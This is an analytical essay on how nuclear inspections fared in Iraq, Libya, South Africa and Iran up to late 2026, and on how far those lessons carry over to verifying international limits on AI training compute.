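The ceasefire resolution after the 1991 Gulf War ordered Iraq to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Trade sanctions would stay in place until the Security Council was satisfied. In a talk at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) pointed out that even full compliance would not lift the sanctions automatically. The Council would decide, and several of its members had just fought Iraq.

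Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to tell the inspectors everything, because they thought programmes with thousands of employees were impossible to hide. But Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, decided to admit only what foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying nuclear equipment away from a base, and by the end of 1991 Iraq had a reputation for cheating that it never lost.

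Yet the pressure was working. During 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed or dismantled most of the weapons and equipment it had not declared, along with many of the records. That August Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and "they didn't give us anything in exchange". Pauly takes this remark from recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping the Council would lift the sanctions at once, but it did not. The following year Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to force a decision on the sanctions, then backed down.

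Meanwhile, American policy was moving away from the bargain. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it official policy to seek Saddam's removal. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He had good reason to think that complying would not get sanctions lifted.

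The inspectors were also getting closer to Saddam. From 1996 UNSCOM investigated how Iraq had hidden its weapons. The Special Security Office had organised the hiding and also protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal serious weapons work, so inspectors wanted to enter them too. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had worried about spies among the inspectors since 1991, and in January 1999 American officials acknowledged having collected intelligence through UNSCOM.

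Iraq stopped cooperating with UN weapons inspectors in August 1998. In November the United States and Britain threatened to attack, and Iraq promised to resume cooperation but soon broke the promise. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. The bombing did not restore the inspections, and Iraq had no UN inspectors for almost four years. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that sanctions had been enough to bear and that having inspectors as well had been too much.

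Coe and Vaynman attribute the breakdown mainly to the danger that inspections posed to Saddam, and Pauly to the lack of any reward. Each explanation fits part of the record. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like the palaces and the Special Security Office, which the lack of a reward can't explain. But Saddam's security had been at stake for years before Iraq broke off cooperation altogether, and by then its leaders had concluded that sanctions would stay whatever they did. Coe and Vaynman probably overstate their case when they say that without that danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. Until 1995 Iraq had real secrets to keep, and by 1998 the United States openly wanted more than disarmament.

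### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

In 1998 Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". This was close to the truth, but few people outside Iraq believed it. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains that the sanctions stayed while Iraq denied its old programmes, but revealing more about them made the UN Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions. Iraq's early declarations had been false, so each honest addition also proved an earlier lie.

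When Hussein Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq's leaders did not know what he would tell inspectors and American intelligence, so they decided to release nearly everything and steered inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamil's chicken farm. After the 2003 war, the CIA concluded that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, however, Western analysts took the disclosures as evidence of how well Iraq could hide things, because it turned out to have done far more than inspectors had suspected to put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads.

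Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 made proof harder still, because inspectors could not count warheads that it said it had blown up years earlier, and it had also got rid of much of the paperwork. Saddam could not rely on his own officials either. Braut-Hegghammer found that his ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate with the inspectors, but some people still kept documents back. A few hid them in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for a new government. Even some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said there were no weapons, so foreigners' doubts were understandable.

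South Africa also concealed its past but had an easier time. It built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before accepting full IAEA inspections in 1991. It declared its weapons-grade uranium but not the bombs, and the inspectors did not ask about them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in March 1993. The IAEA then checked the transfer records and concluded that the weapons makers had returned all the uranium. Pauly notes that inspectors still needed until 2010 to confirm that no significant quantity was missing, because they had to measure the contents of every waste drum. They had that much time because nobody was threatening to invade South Africa over the gaps.

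### Inspectors return, and war follows

Inspectors returned to Iraq after the Security Council passed a new resolution in November 2002. Their chief, Hans Blix, later described an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview. Pauly admits that his theory does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors in, because the United States had given him little reason to expect mercy.

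The inequality suggests why Iraq let inspectors in. Iraq had no weapons left to protect, so it gained little by keeping inspectors out, while Saddam stood to lose everything in an invasion. If the gain from keeping inspectors out (G) is 5 and the loss from an attack (L) is 100, a state should comply even if that lowers the chance of attack by only six percentage points. The threat may have worked partly because earlier pressure had disarmed Iraq.

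Complying probably did little to lower Iraq's risk of war. President Bush had said in an April 2002 interview that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go". The inspectors found no stocks of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, and began dismantling them. Early in 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that its troops could not stay near Iraq at high readiness through the hot summer, so the same troop build-up that had got the inspectors in now limited the time they had. In February an Iraqi official told Blix that war was coming and that "nothing you or we can do will stop it". The final American ultimatum in March demanded that Saddam leave the country, and Bush said privately that the army would go in even if Saddam left.

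Historians disagree about whether any inspection report could have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro similarly argue on the blog Duck of Minerva that the main aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The other school holds that the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case a clean report would have changed nothing.

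If the United States was acting out of fear, a report that inspectors had found no weapons could have helped, but only if American leaders had believed it. After the 1990s they were inclined to take a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding. Some also distrusted Blix, the chief inspector. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) collects press criticism of him, some of it from before his inspectors arrived. Whatever its motive, the United States invaded even though Iraq was cooperating with inspectors more than it had in years.

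In Pauly's account, the invasion of Iraq made Iran fear an American attack, so it cut back its work on a nuclear weapon in 2003 even though nobody had tried to reassure it. A severe enough threat can therefore succeed without much reassurance. But Iran moved the rest of its programme underground and into work it could more easily deny.

### Libya's bargain

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. By the following September everything it had bought from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had left the country.

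Libya had been exploring a deal in secret talks since 1999, and the 2003 negotiations began before the invasion of Iraq. Supporters of the war nevertheless credited the threat of force, and Vice President Dick Cheney liked to point out that Libya announced it would give up its nuclear programme five days after American troops captured Saddam. In fact, the capture made Muammar Gaddafi hesitate, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to telephone him to save the deal. Gaddafi was certainly afraid, and his son contacted British intelligence in early 2003, with an invasion of Iraq in prospect. But when his fear of an American attack rose after September 2001, he bought a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

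Sanctions were a much older reason for Libya to bargain. In 2003 it produced about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. The Security Council suspended its sanctions in April 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. The United States kept its own sanctions in place, pending an end to Libya's weapons programmes. Libya could therefore make one concession at a time and get something for each. Sanctions help explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal, but not why he made one in December 2003.

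Pauly mostly credits the way the negotiators handled the talks, which they kept secret from Israel and from hawkish American officials. In October 2003 American and British agents intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They told the Libyans privately, and Gaddafi's son later said that this discretion had convinced his father that the Americans and British were not looking for a pretext for war. Within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts, though it still claimed that its nuclear programme was peaceful. In November the CIA played the Libyans a recording of their nuclear chief discussing centrifuges with Khan. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over designs for a warhead.

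The sequence fits Pauly's argument well, but privately showing a government evidence of its guilt also puts pressure on it. At the November meeting, an American negotiator remarked that in other circumstances the secretary of state might have talked about the evidence at the UN. Most of the accounts also come from participants, who had reason to stress their own tact or good faith.

The rival explanations concern different parts of Libya's decision. The invasion of Iraq made it more dangerous to keep the programme, the private assurances made it seem safer to give it up, and sanctions relief added a reward. The programme may also have been worth little. Braut-Hegghammer, quoted by Pauly, considers it more of a plan than a programme, but Pauly replies that Gaddafi believed in it and kept spending on it. Too much changed in one year to tell which factor mattered most, but a greater threat with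 little assurance had failed in 2001.

### What 2011 did to later promises

In June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to use force against the other's territory or political independence. The United States made no such written promise. Britain and the United States both joined the air campaign that helped to topple Gaddafi in 2011.

Pauly compared the published accounts of the White House meetings where President Barack Obama's advisers debated the intervention. None of the senior officials appears to have brought up the 2003 bargain. A few younger staff members warned that countries such as Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons as a hedge against an American attack, but the discussion moved on. The Americans don't seem to have considered the promise made to Gaddafi. He had made the bargain with Bush and Blair, who had both left office by 2011.

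A promise of restraint has to last for as long as the state stays disarmed. A 5 percent chance of attack each year adds up to about 34 percent over eight years, roughly the time between Libya's bargain and Gaddafi's fall. In the first illustration in the table, raising the chance of attack after compliance from 10 to 34 percent would cut the loss avoided by complying from 50 to 26, and the state would no longer comply. A state that violates also faces years of danger, but it may expect to be safer once it has a bomb.

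Libya's experience probably made later promises harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports survey experiments in which a reputation for going back on past bargains made a government's assurances less credible. The respondents were not dictators, but a dictator has more to lose than they did by trusting a promise that is later broken.

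Iran nevertheless accepted strict inspections in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's fall, though inspectors can no longer reach its enriched uranium. Pauly notes that Iran began negotiating only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, and that American negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions from their complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. Domestic politics may also have helped. Iran had elected Rouhani in 2013, and Vaynman argues in a new book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that the uncertainty after a change of leader can make rivals more willing to accept arms control.

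## Iran since June 2025: strikes on inspected sites

IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting Iran's main enrichment plants when Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The strikes wrecked the plants, and inspectors have not returned. They have been unable to check what happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60 percent.

### June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board a report on four places where Iran had done nuclear work or kept nuclear material without declaring it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* explains that the report contained clear evidence of past violations but no evidence of a current secret programme. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not fully cooperated since 2019 with the investigation of such places.

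The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to the IAEA, Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it. But Iran had stopped applying that rule in February 2021 and gone back to an older one, which let it wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. The announcement may have been a reply to the Board. In November 2024 Iran had responded to another critical resolution by saying it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* This time it also agreed to let inspectors visit the new plant, which they planned to do on 13 June.

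Israel attacked that day and continued its strikes until 24 June. The United States bombed three of Iran's nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA called off the visit, stopped all its inspections in Iran and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists 8 that the attacks affected, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and 13 that they did not. The remaining facility is the new plant at Isfahan, which no inspector has seen.

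### A partial return

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited its security and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). Grossi had, however, told the Board on the first day of the war that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He responded to the law by saying that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

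Inspectors returned to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr at the end of August. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on how to resume inspections. Iran promised a report on the bombed facilities and the material in them "at the earliest possible time", but never delivered it. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors gave notice after the agreement of visits to undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, and Iran at first let them into only one, a research reactor in Tehran.

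UN sanctions returned under snapback at the end of September. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report on the size and location of Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Yet Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites. They had visited 7 of the 13 by mid-November and 12 by mid-February 2026. The thirteenth, a power plant in early construction, contained no nuclear material.

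The inspectors made no progress at the bombed sites. In a letter of 2 February, Iran called normal safeguards there "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and the continuing threats. It added that more cooperation would be possible if the threats were removed, but Grossi answered that Iran's cooperation could not depend on that condition. Satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The inspectors could not tell what the vehicles were doing because Iran did not let them into the tunnels when they asked.

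American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. Technical talks were due to follow in Vienna the next week.

### The second war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections stopped once more. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), records damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a plant that made heavy water for reactors, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. A ceasefire began on 8 April. In a memorandum of 18 June, Iran and the United States gave themselves 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but the deadline passed on 17 August without a deal.

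Because of the second war, the inspectors lost most of the access they had regained. From March to November 2026 they visited only Bushehr, in June and September. The reactor there runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so it was never the main worry. The IAEA's reports describe the visits to other sites during the winter, although the Associated Press has reported that Bushehr is the only facility inspected since June 2025. In February 2026 the IAEA could still say that nobody had been separating plutonium at the Tehran research reactor in late December, but by June it could no longer give any such assurance.

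In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3 (China, Russia and Niger), with 8 abstentions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Board had repeatedly put off this required step since June 2025 to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It had referred North Korea on the same day it found that country in non-compliance. The delay probably made little practical difference, since Russia and China can veto any new penalty.

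### The November report and the replies

The IAEA's latest report on Iran, dated 13 November 2026, is confidential, but news agencies have seen it. According to the Associated Press, Iran says in the report that talks on resuming inspections cannot go ahead while the American president openly threatens more attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran also says it remains committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allow. It objects to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stresses that whatever the IAEA learns must stay confidential. The IAEA suggested that Iran take gradual, technical steps towards letting inspectors back in.

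The inspectors still do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is inside the bombed tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

When the Board met on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 7 December the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and that Iran was not considering access to the damaged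 sites.

The Western governments have the better legal case, because Iran's safeguards agreement contains no exception for a country under threat. But Najafi is partly right about why inspections were disrupted. Inspectors were due to visit the new plant in June 2025, but the attack prevented the visit, and the danger kept them out of Iran for about eleven weeks. Since then Iran has decided where they may go, but it has done so under the threat of another attack, which came in February.

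Iran owes the IAEA a report that would have to say where its highly enriched uranium is. The United States wants Iran to give up that uranium, and Iranian leaders could reasonably fear that the report would be used as a list of targets. President Trump has also threatened to attack Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that Iran says is not a nuclear site, according to Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026). Iran therefore has little reason to think that letting inspectors in would make an attack less likely. It was attacked a second time after admitting them to nearly every undamaged site. But it had kept them away from the uranium that most worried its enemies, so nobody can say whether fuller cooperation would have prevented the war.

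### What the strikes destroyed

The June 2025 strikes did severe physical damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's research group, concluded that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Stuxnet had broken about a thousand at most. The institute saw no remaining way for Iran to make weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. The Israeli research institute INSS (2025) reported that, six months after the strikes, the IAEA had found no satellite evidence that Iran was enriching again. Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped.

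Estimates of the delay came within weeks and were far apart:

- A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months.
- Grossi said in a television interview that Iran could be enriching again within months.
- The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, spoke of one to two years, probably closer to two.
- Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Grossi was talking about how soon Iran could get some centrifuges spinning, while the Israelis meant its ability to build a weapon. None of the estimates is based on an inspection of the damage, and they remain untested because the second war did further damage before anyone could see how fast Iran would rebuild.

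As with Osirak, nobody knows when Iran would have had a bomb without the strikes. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to build one if it decided to. If Gabbard was right, that delay was useful, but less so than the same delay to a bomb already under construction, because Iran had no completion date to postpone.

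Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived the strikes. The IAEA and Western governments think so, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, and in late 2025 Grossi thought the whole stock was still at the bombed sites. But as the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material and would explain them in due time.

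If Iran can recover the uranium, losing so many centrifuges is a smaller setback than it seems, because they had already done nearly all the work of enriching it and a much smaller plant could do the rest.

### What inspectors can no longer say

The table compares what inspectors could establish about Iran's nuclear programme just before the strikes with what they can establish now.

| Subject | May 2025 | November 2026 |
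|---|---|---|
| Amount and location of highly enriched uranium | Known, nearly all of it measured | Unknown |
| Activity at the main enrichment plants | Known from regular visits | Satellite pictures only |
| Centrifuges installed at those plants | Counted | Unknown |
| Centrifuges made elsewhere | Unknown since February 2021 | Unknown |
| Undeclared sites | No credible assurance since February 2021 | No credible assurance |
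| Fuel at Bushehr | Checked | Checked |

Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, so the strikes did not cause all of the gaps in their knowledge. But before the strikes, inspectors still had a good record of the declared uranium and plants, which they have now lost.

That record was good. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium and estimated only the other 8 from the plants' operating records. The whole figure is now a year and a half out of date. In June 2026 the Board noted in a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 even about Iran's previously declared material.

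Continuity of knowledge will also be hard to rebuild, even if Iran gives inspectors full access. Inspectors could weigh whatever uranium they found in the tunnels, but if some was missing, they would have to work out whether the bombs had scattered it or someone had removed it. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so a shortfall of less than a tenth of the stock could be enough for a bomb.

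### Did force succeed?

Supporters of the strikes can argue that reducing a growing danger was worth more than having exact knowledge of it. Inspectors had watched the stockpile grow without being able to stop it. The 2015 deal allowed Iran about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium, and by June 2025 it had almost 9,900, about 49 times as much. Iran is also the only state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have enriched uranium to 60 percent. Sanctions had not reversed this, and the Security Council was unlikely to. The strikes put the plants out of action within twelve days.

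Critics reply that Iran still has the material for a bomb and now has more reason to build one. The nuclear expert Matthew Bunn (2026), in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, expects the war to leave a weaker but more hard-line government that is more determined to build a bomb. He thinks Iran still has much of the equipment and expertise it would need, and enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons. Erin Dumbacher, in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that air strikes alone can't eliminate a programme of this size. She thinks other governments may learn from the strikes to hide their nuclear work.

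The critics have stronger evidence for their claims about the uranium than for their claims about motive. Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no public evidence shows that it has decided to build a weapon. It is plausible that the bombing made Iran more eager to have one, especially after what happened in Iraq, but so far this claim rests on expert judgement. After two attacks in nine months, Iran's government may also conclude that another attempt is too dangerous.

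The strikes hit the part of the programme that inspectors could see best. Before the war, the main fear was that Iran would move its uranium to a secret plant. The bombing knocked out the declared plants but left the uranium, and inspectors can no longer warn anyone if it is moved. Supporters of the strikes can answer that a secret plant needs centrifuges and the bombing ruined many of the workshops that made them. That would make a hidden programme slower, and perhaps easier for intelligence agencies to spot.

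A measurement of the uranium at Isfahan and the other bombed sites would do the most to settle the argument. If nearly all 440.9 kilograms were still there, untouched since June 2025, the loss of inspection would have been a serious risk that did no lasting harm. If a large part had been removed before the strikes, they missed their most important target. If a large part disappeared afterwards, the critics would be largely right, since inspectors making monthly checks would probably have noticed.

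An empty hall at the new Isfahan plant would suggest that the strikes came in time to stop it. A plant full of working centrifuges would mean that Iran's capacity had survived, as would centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes as a candidate for rebuilding the programme. If Iran has no bomb in 2030, that will prove less, because the strikes may have worked or Iran may never have meant to build one.

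Motive would be the hardest to establish. It would take Iranian records showing whether the leadership ordered a weapon and, if so, whether before or after June 2025. Historians have such records for Iraq, but only because American troops captured them in 2003, twenty-two years after the raid on Osirak.

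## How far compute resembles nuclear material

If inspectors return to Isfahan, they can weigh whatever uranium they find there. If they visited a data centre a year after a forbidden training run, they would find the same chips as before the run and would need records to learn what the chips had done. This makes a compute limit harder to enforce than a uranium limit, though compute also has some advantages over uranium.

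In an early study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expressed "qualified optimism" that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would pose no worse problems than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nonproliferation, missile limits and test bans, but inspections under the IAEA's older agreements missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

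This record is weaker evidence than it seems. Baker could find only one country, Iran, that may have sought a weapon while applying the Additional Protocol, so the protocol has hardly been tested. Baker also counted only failures to detect, which excludes North Korea, where inspectors noticed the problem within months but other governments still could not stop the programme.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, changes quickly and is largely privately owned. Hatz replies that these differences are useful too, because they can show that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for AI. The table compares six properties.

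| Property | Nuclear material | AI compute | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Leaves particles behind | Large sites use a lot of power, but training leaves no residue | Easier during a large run, harder afterwards |
| Supply | Many countries mine uranium | A few companies make advanced chips | Easier, for now |
| Civilian use | Narrow, mostly in separate plants | Very wide, often on shared machines | Harder |
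| What the limit covers | Mostly what a state has | What the chips do | Harder |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | A finished model is a file | Harder |
| Who holds it | Mostly governments | Mostly companies, in powerful countries | Mixed |

### Finding the machines

A large training run needs thousands of chips and enough electricity and cooling to run them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, and that electricity meters roughly indicate how much computing a site does. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm. A training run also leaves no traces like those that inspectors found at Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop.

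Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Compute most resembles uranium in its supply. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated production. Chips can also be counted individually, like fuel rods, so an inspector's count should match the records exactly.

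This advantage is limited because companies have already bought many chips that nobody tracked from the factory. Ansari also warns that manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, so the advantage may not last.

### Shared machines

Almost every technology that matters to an army also has civilian uses, but governments have still managed to limit some of these technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why some can be limited and others can't by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

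Peaceful and military nuclear work look very similar, but nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly kept in dedicated plants. An inspector in an enrichment hall learns little about a country's tanks or car industry, which helps explain why governments accepted such intrusive visits. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the worst combination, a technology that is widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Of the 24 weapon technologies they studied, five were in the dead zone or ended up there, including drones and cyber weapons. Only one of the five, biotechnology, produced an arms control agreement, and that treaty has no inspectorate.

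Satellites became harder to limit by agreement over time. In 1967 governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The agreement needed no inspections because American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for. By the 1980s armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much sensitive information.

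Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their data because a chip is only a component of a weapon, so applying their argument to compute is an extrapolation. The same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies, which suggests that inspections would reveal a lot of sensitive information. A limit in FLOP avoids part of the problem because it applies whatever the purpose. Inspectors would have to distinguish a large training run from other work, but not a medical model from a military one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, expect that inspectors will have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. They would have to do so under a limit on capabilities but not under a FLOP limit, though FLOP is a cruder measure of danger.

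### A limit on what chips do

The 2015 deal capped how much enriched uranium Iran could own, whereas a compute limit would let companies own any number of chips and restrict only how they use them. In this respect, a compute limit resembles a ban on nuclear tests. Unlike a training run, however, a nuclear test shakes the ground, and Baker notes that an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

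Scher and Thiergart suggest what they call compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check the records, partly by running samples of the work again, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. This would have to be very thorough. Ten thousand H100 chips at a realistic speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ a year. If the limit on a single run were 10²⁴ FLOP, the unexplained share would have to stay below

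10²⁴ ÷ (1.3 × 10²⁶) ≈ 0.8 percent.

For a site ten times as large, it would have to stay below 0.08 percent.

Late detection is much worse for AI than for nuclear material because anyone who has a finished model can copy it like any other file, while a state that wants a second bomb has to produce more uranium or plutonium. Bombing the data centre would not remove the copies, and a government that wanted to return to compliance could hardly prove that it had deleted them all. South Africa, by contrast, could account for the uranium from its dismantled bombs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) concludes that a regime which discovers a training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Running a model also takes chips, so chip controls would still limit how widely anyone could use the copies.

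It is less clear whether private ownership makes enforcement harder. Governments can license and audit companies more easily than they can inspect each other's armies. But companies also compete for the people who could work as inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that senior engineers at leading AI companies earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

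The larger obstacle is that the leading companies are in the United States and China, which nobody can inspect against their will. The two countries might agree to inspect each other. In the data from 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, the parties to two-state treaties supplied the inspectors themselves 95 percent of the time. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

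### A fixed limit loosens every year

How quickly a compute limit becomes outdated depends on how fast training methods improve. If the compute that a given capability requires falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed today for what the limit then permits = limit × rᵗ.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years, the limit would permit a model that would take 10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to hold the permitted capability constant.

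Recent estimates put the annual gain in training efficiency at close to threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It also uses a newer rate of 3.22-fold a year, but this comes from the falling price of using AI models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets roughly 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but takes a key input from only two families of models.

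| Estimate | Yearly factor | What a limit of 10²⁴ permits after two years, in today's FLOP | Limit that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Threefold a year | 3.0 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| From prices | 3.2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²² |
| From task length | 3.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²² |
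| Halving every 4.5 months | 6.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²² |

The central estimates agree quite well, but the 2024 study's range alone is a threefold to fortyfold loosening in two years. Direct comparisons are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how fast capability improved at similar levels of training compute, and its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest.

A limit that stopped training runs from growing might itself slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may have come from the growth in runs, because some methods help mainly at large scale. But the 2024 study's data end in 2023, and AI systems now do much more of the research. Nobody can write a reliable schedule of reductions into a treaty, so the parties would have to measure progress regularly and agree on each change.

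Each reduction would also allow smaller sites to reach the limit. In a month, about 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations, but 110 are enough for 1.1 × 10²³. Even a limit that kept pace would not stop AI progress altogether. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a ceiling on training compute. Daley points out that some models become more capable, without any new training, when they use more compute to answer a question.

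### Less time to respond

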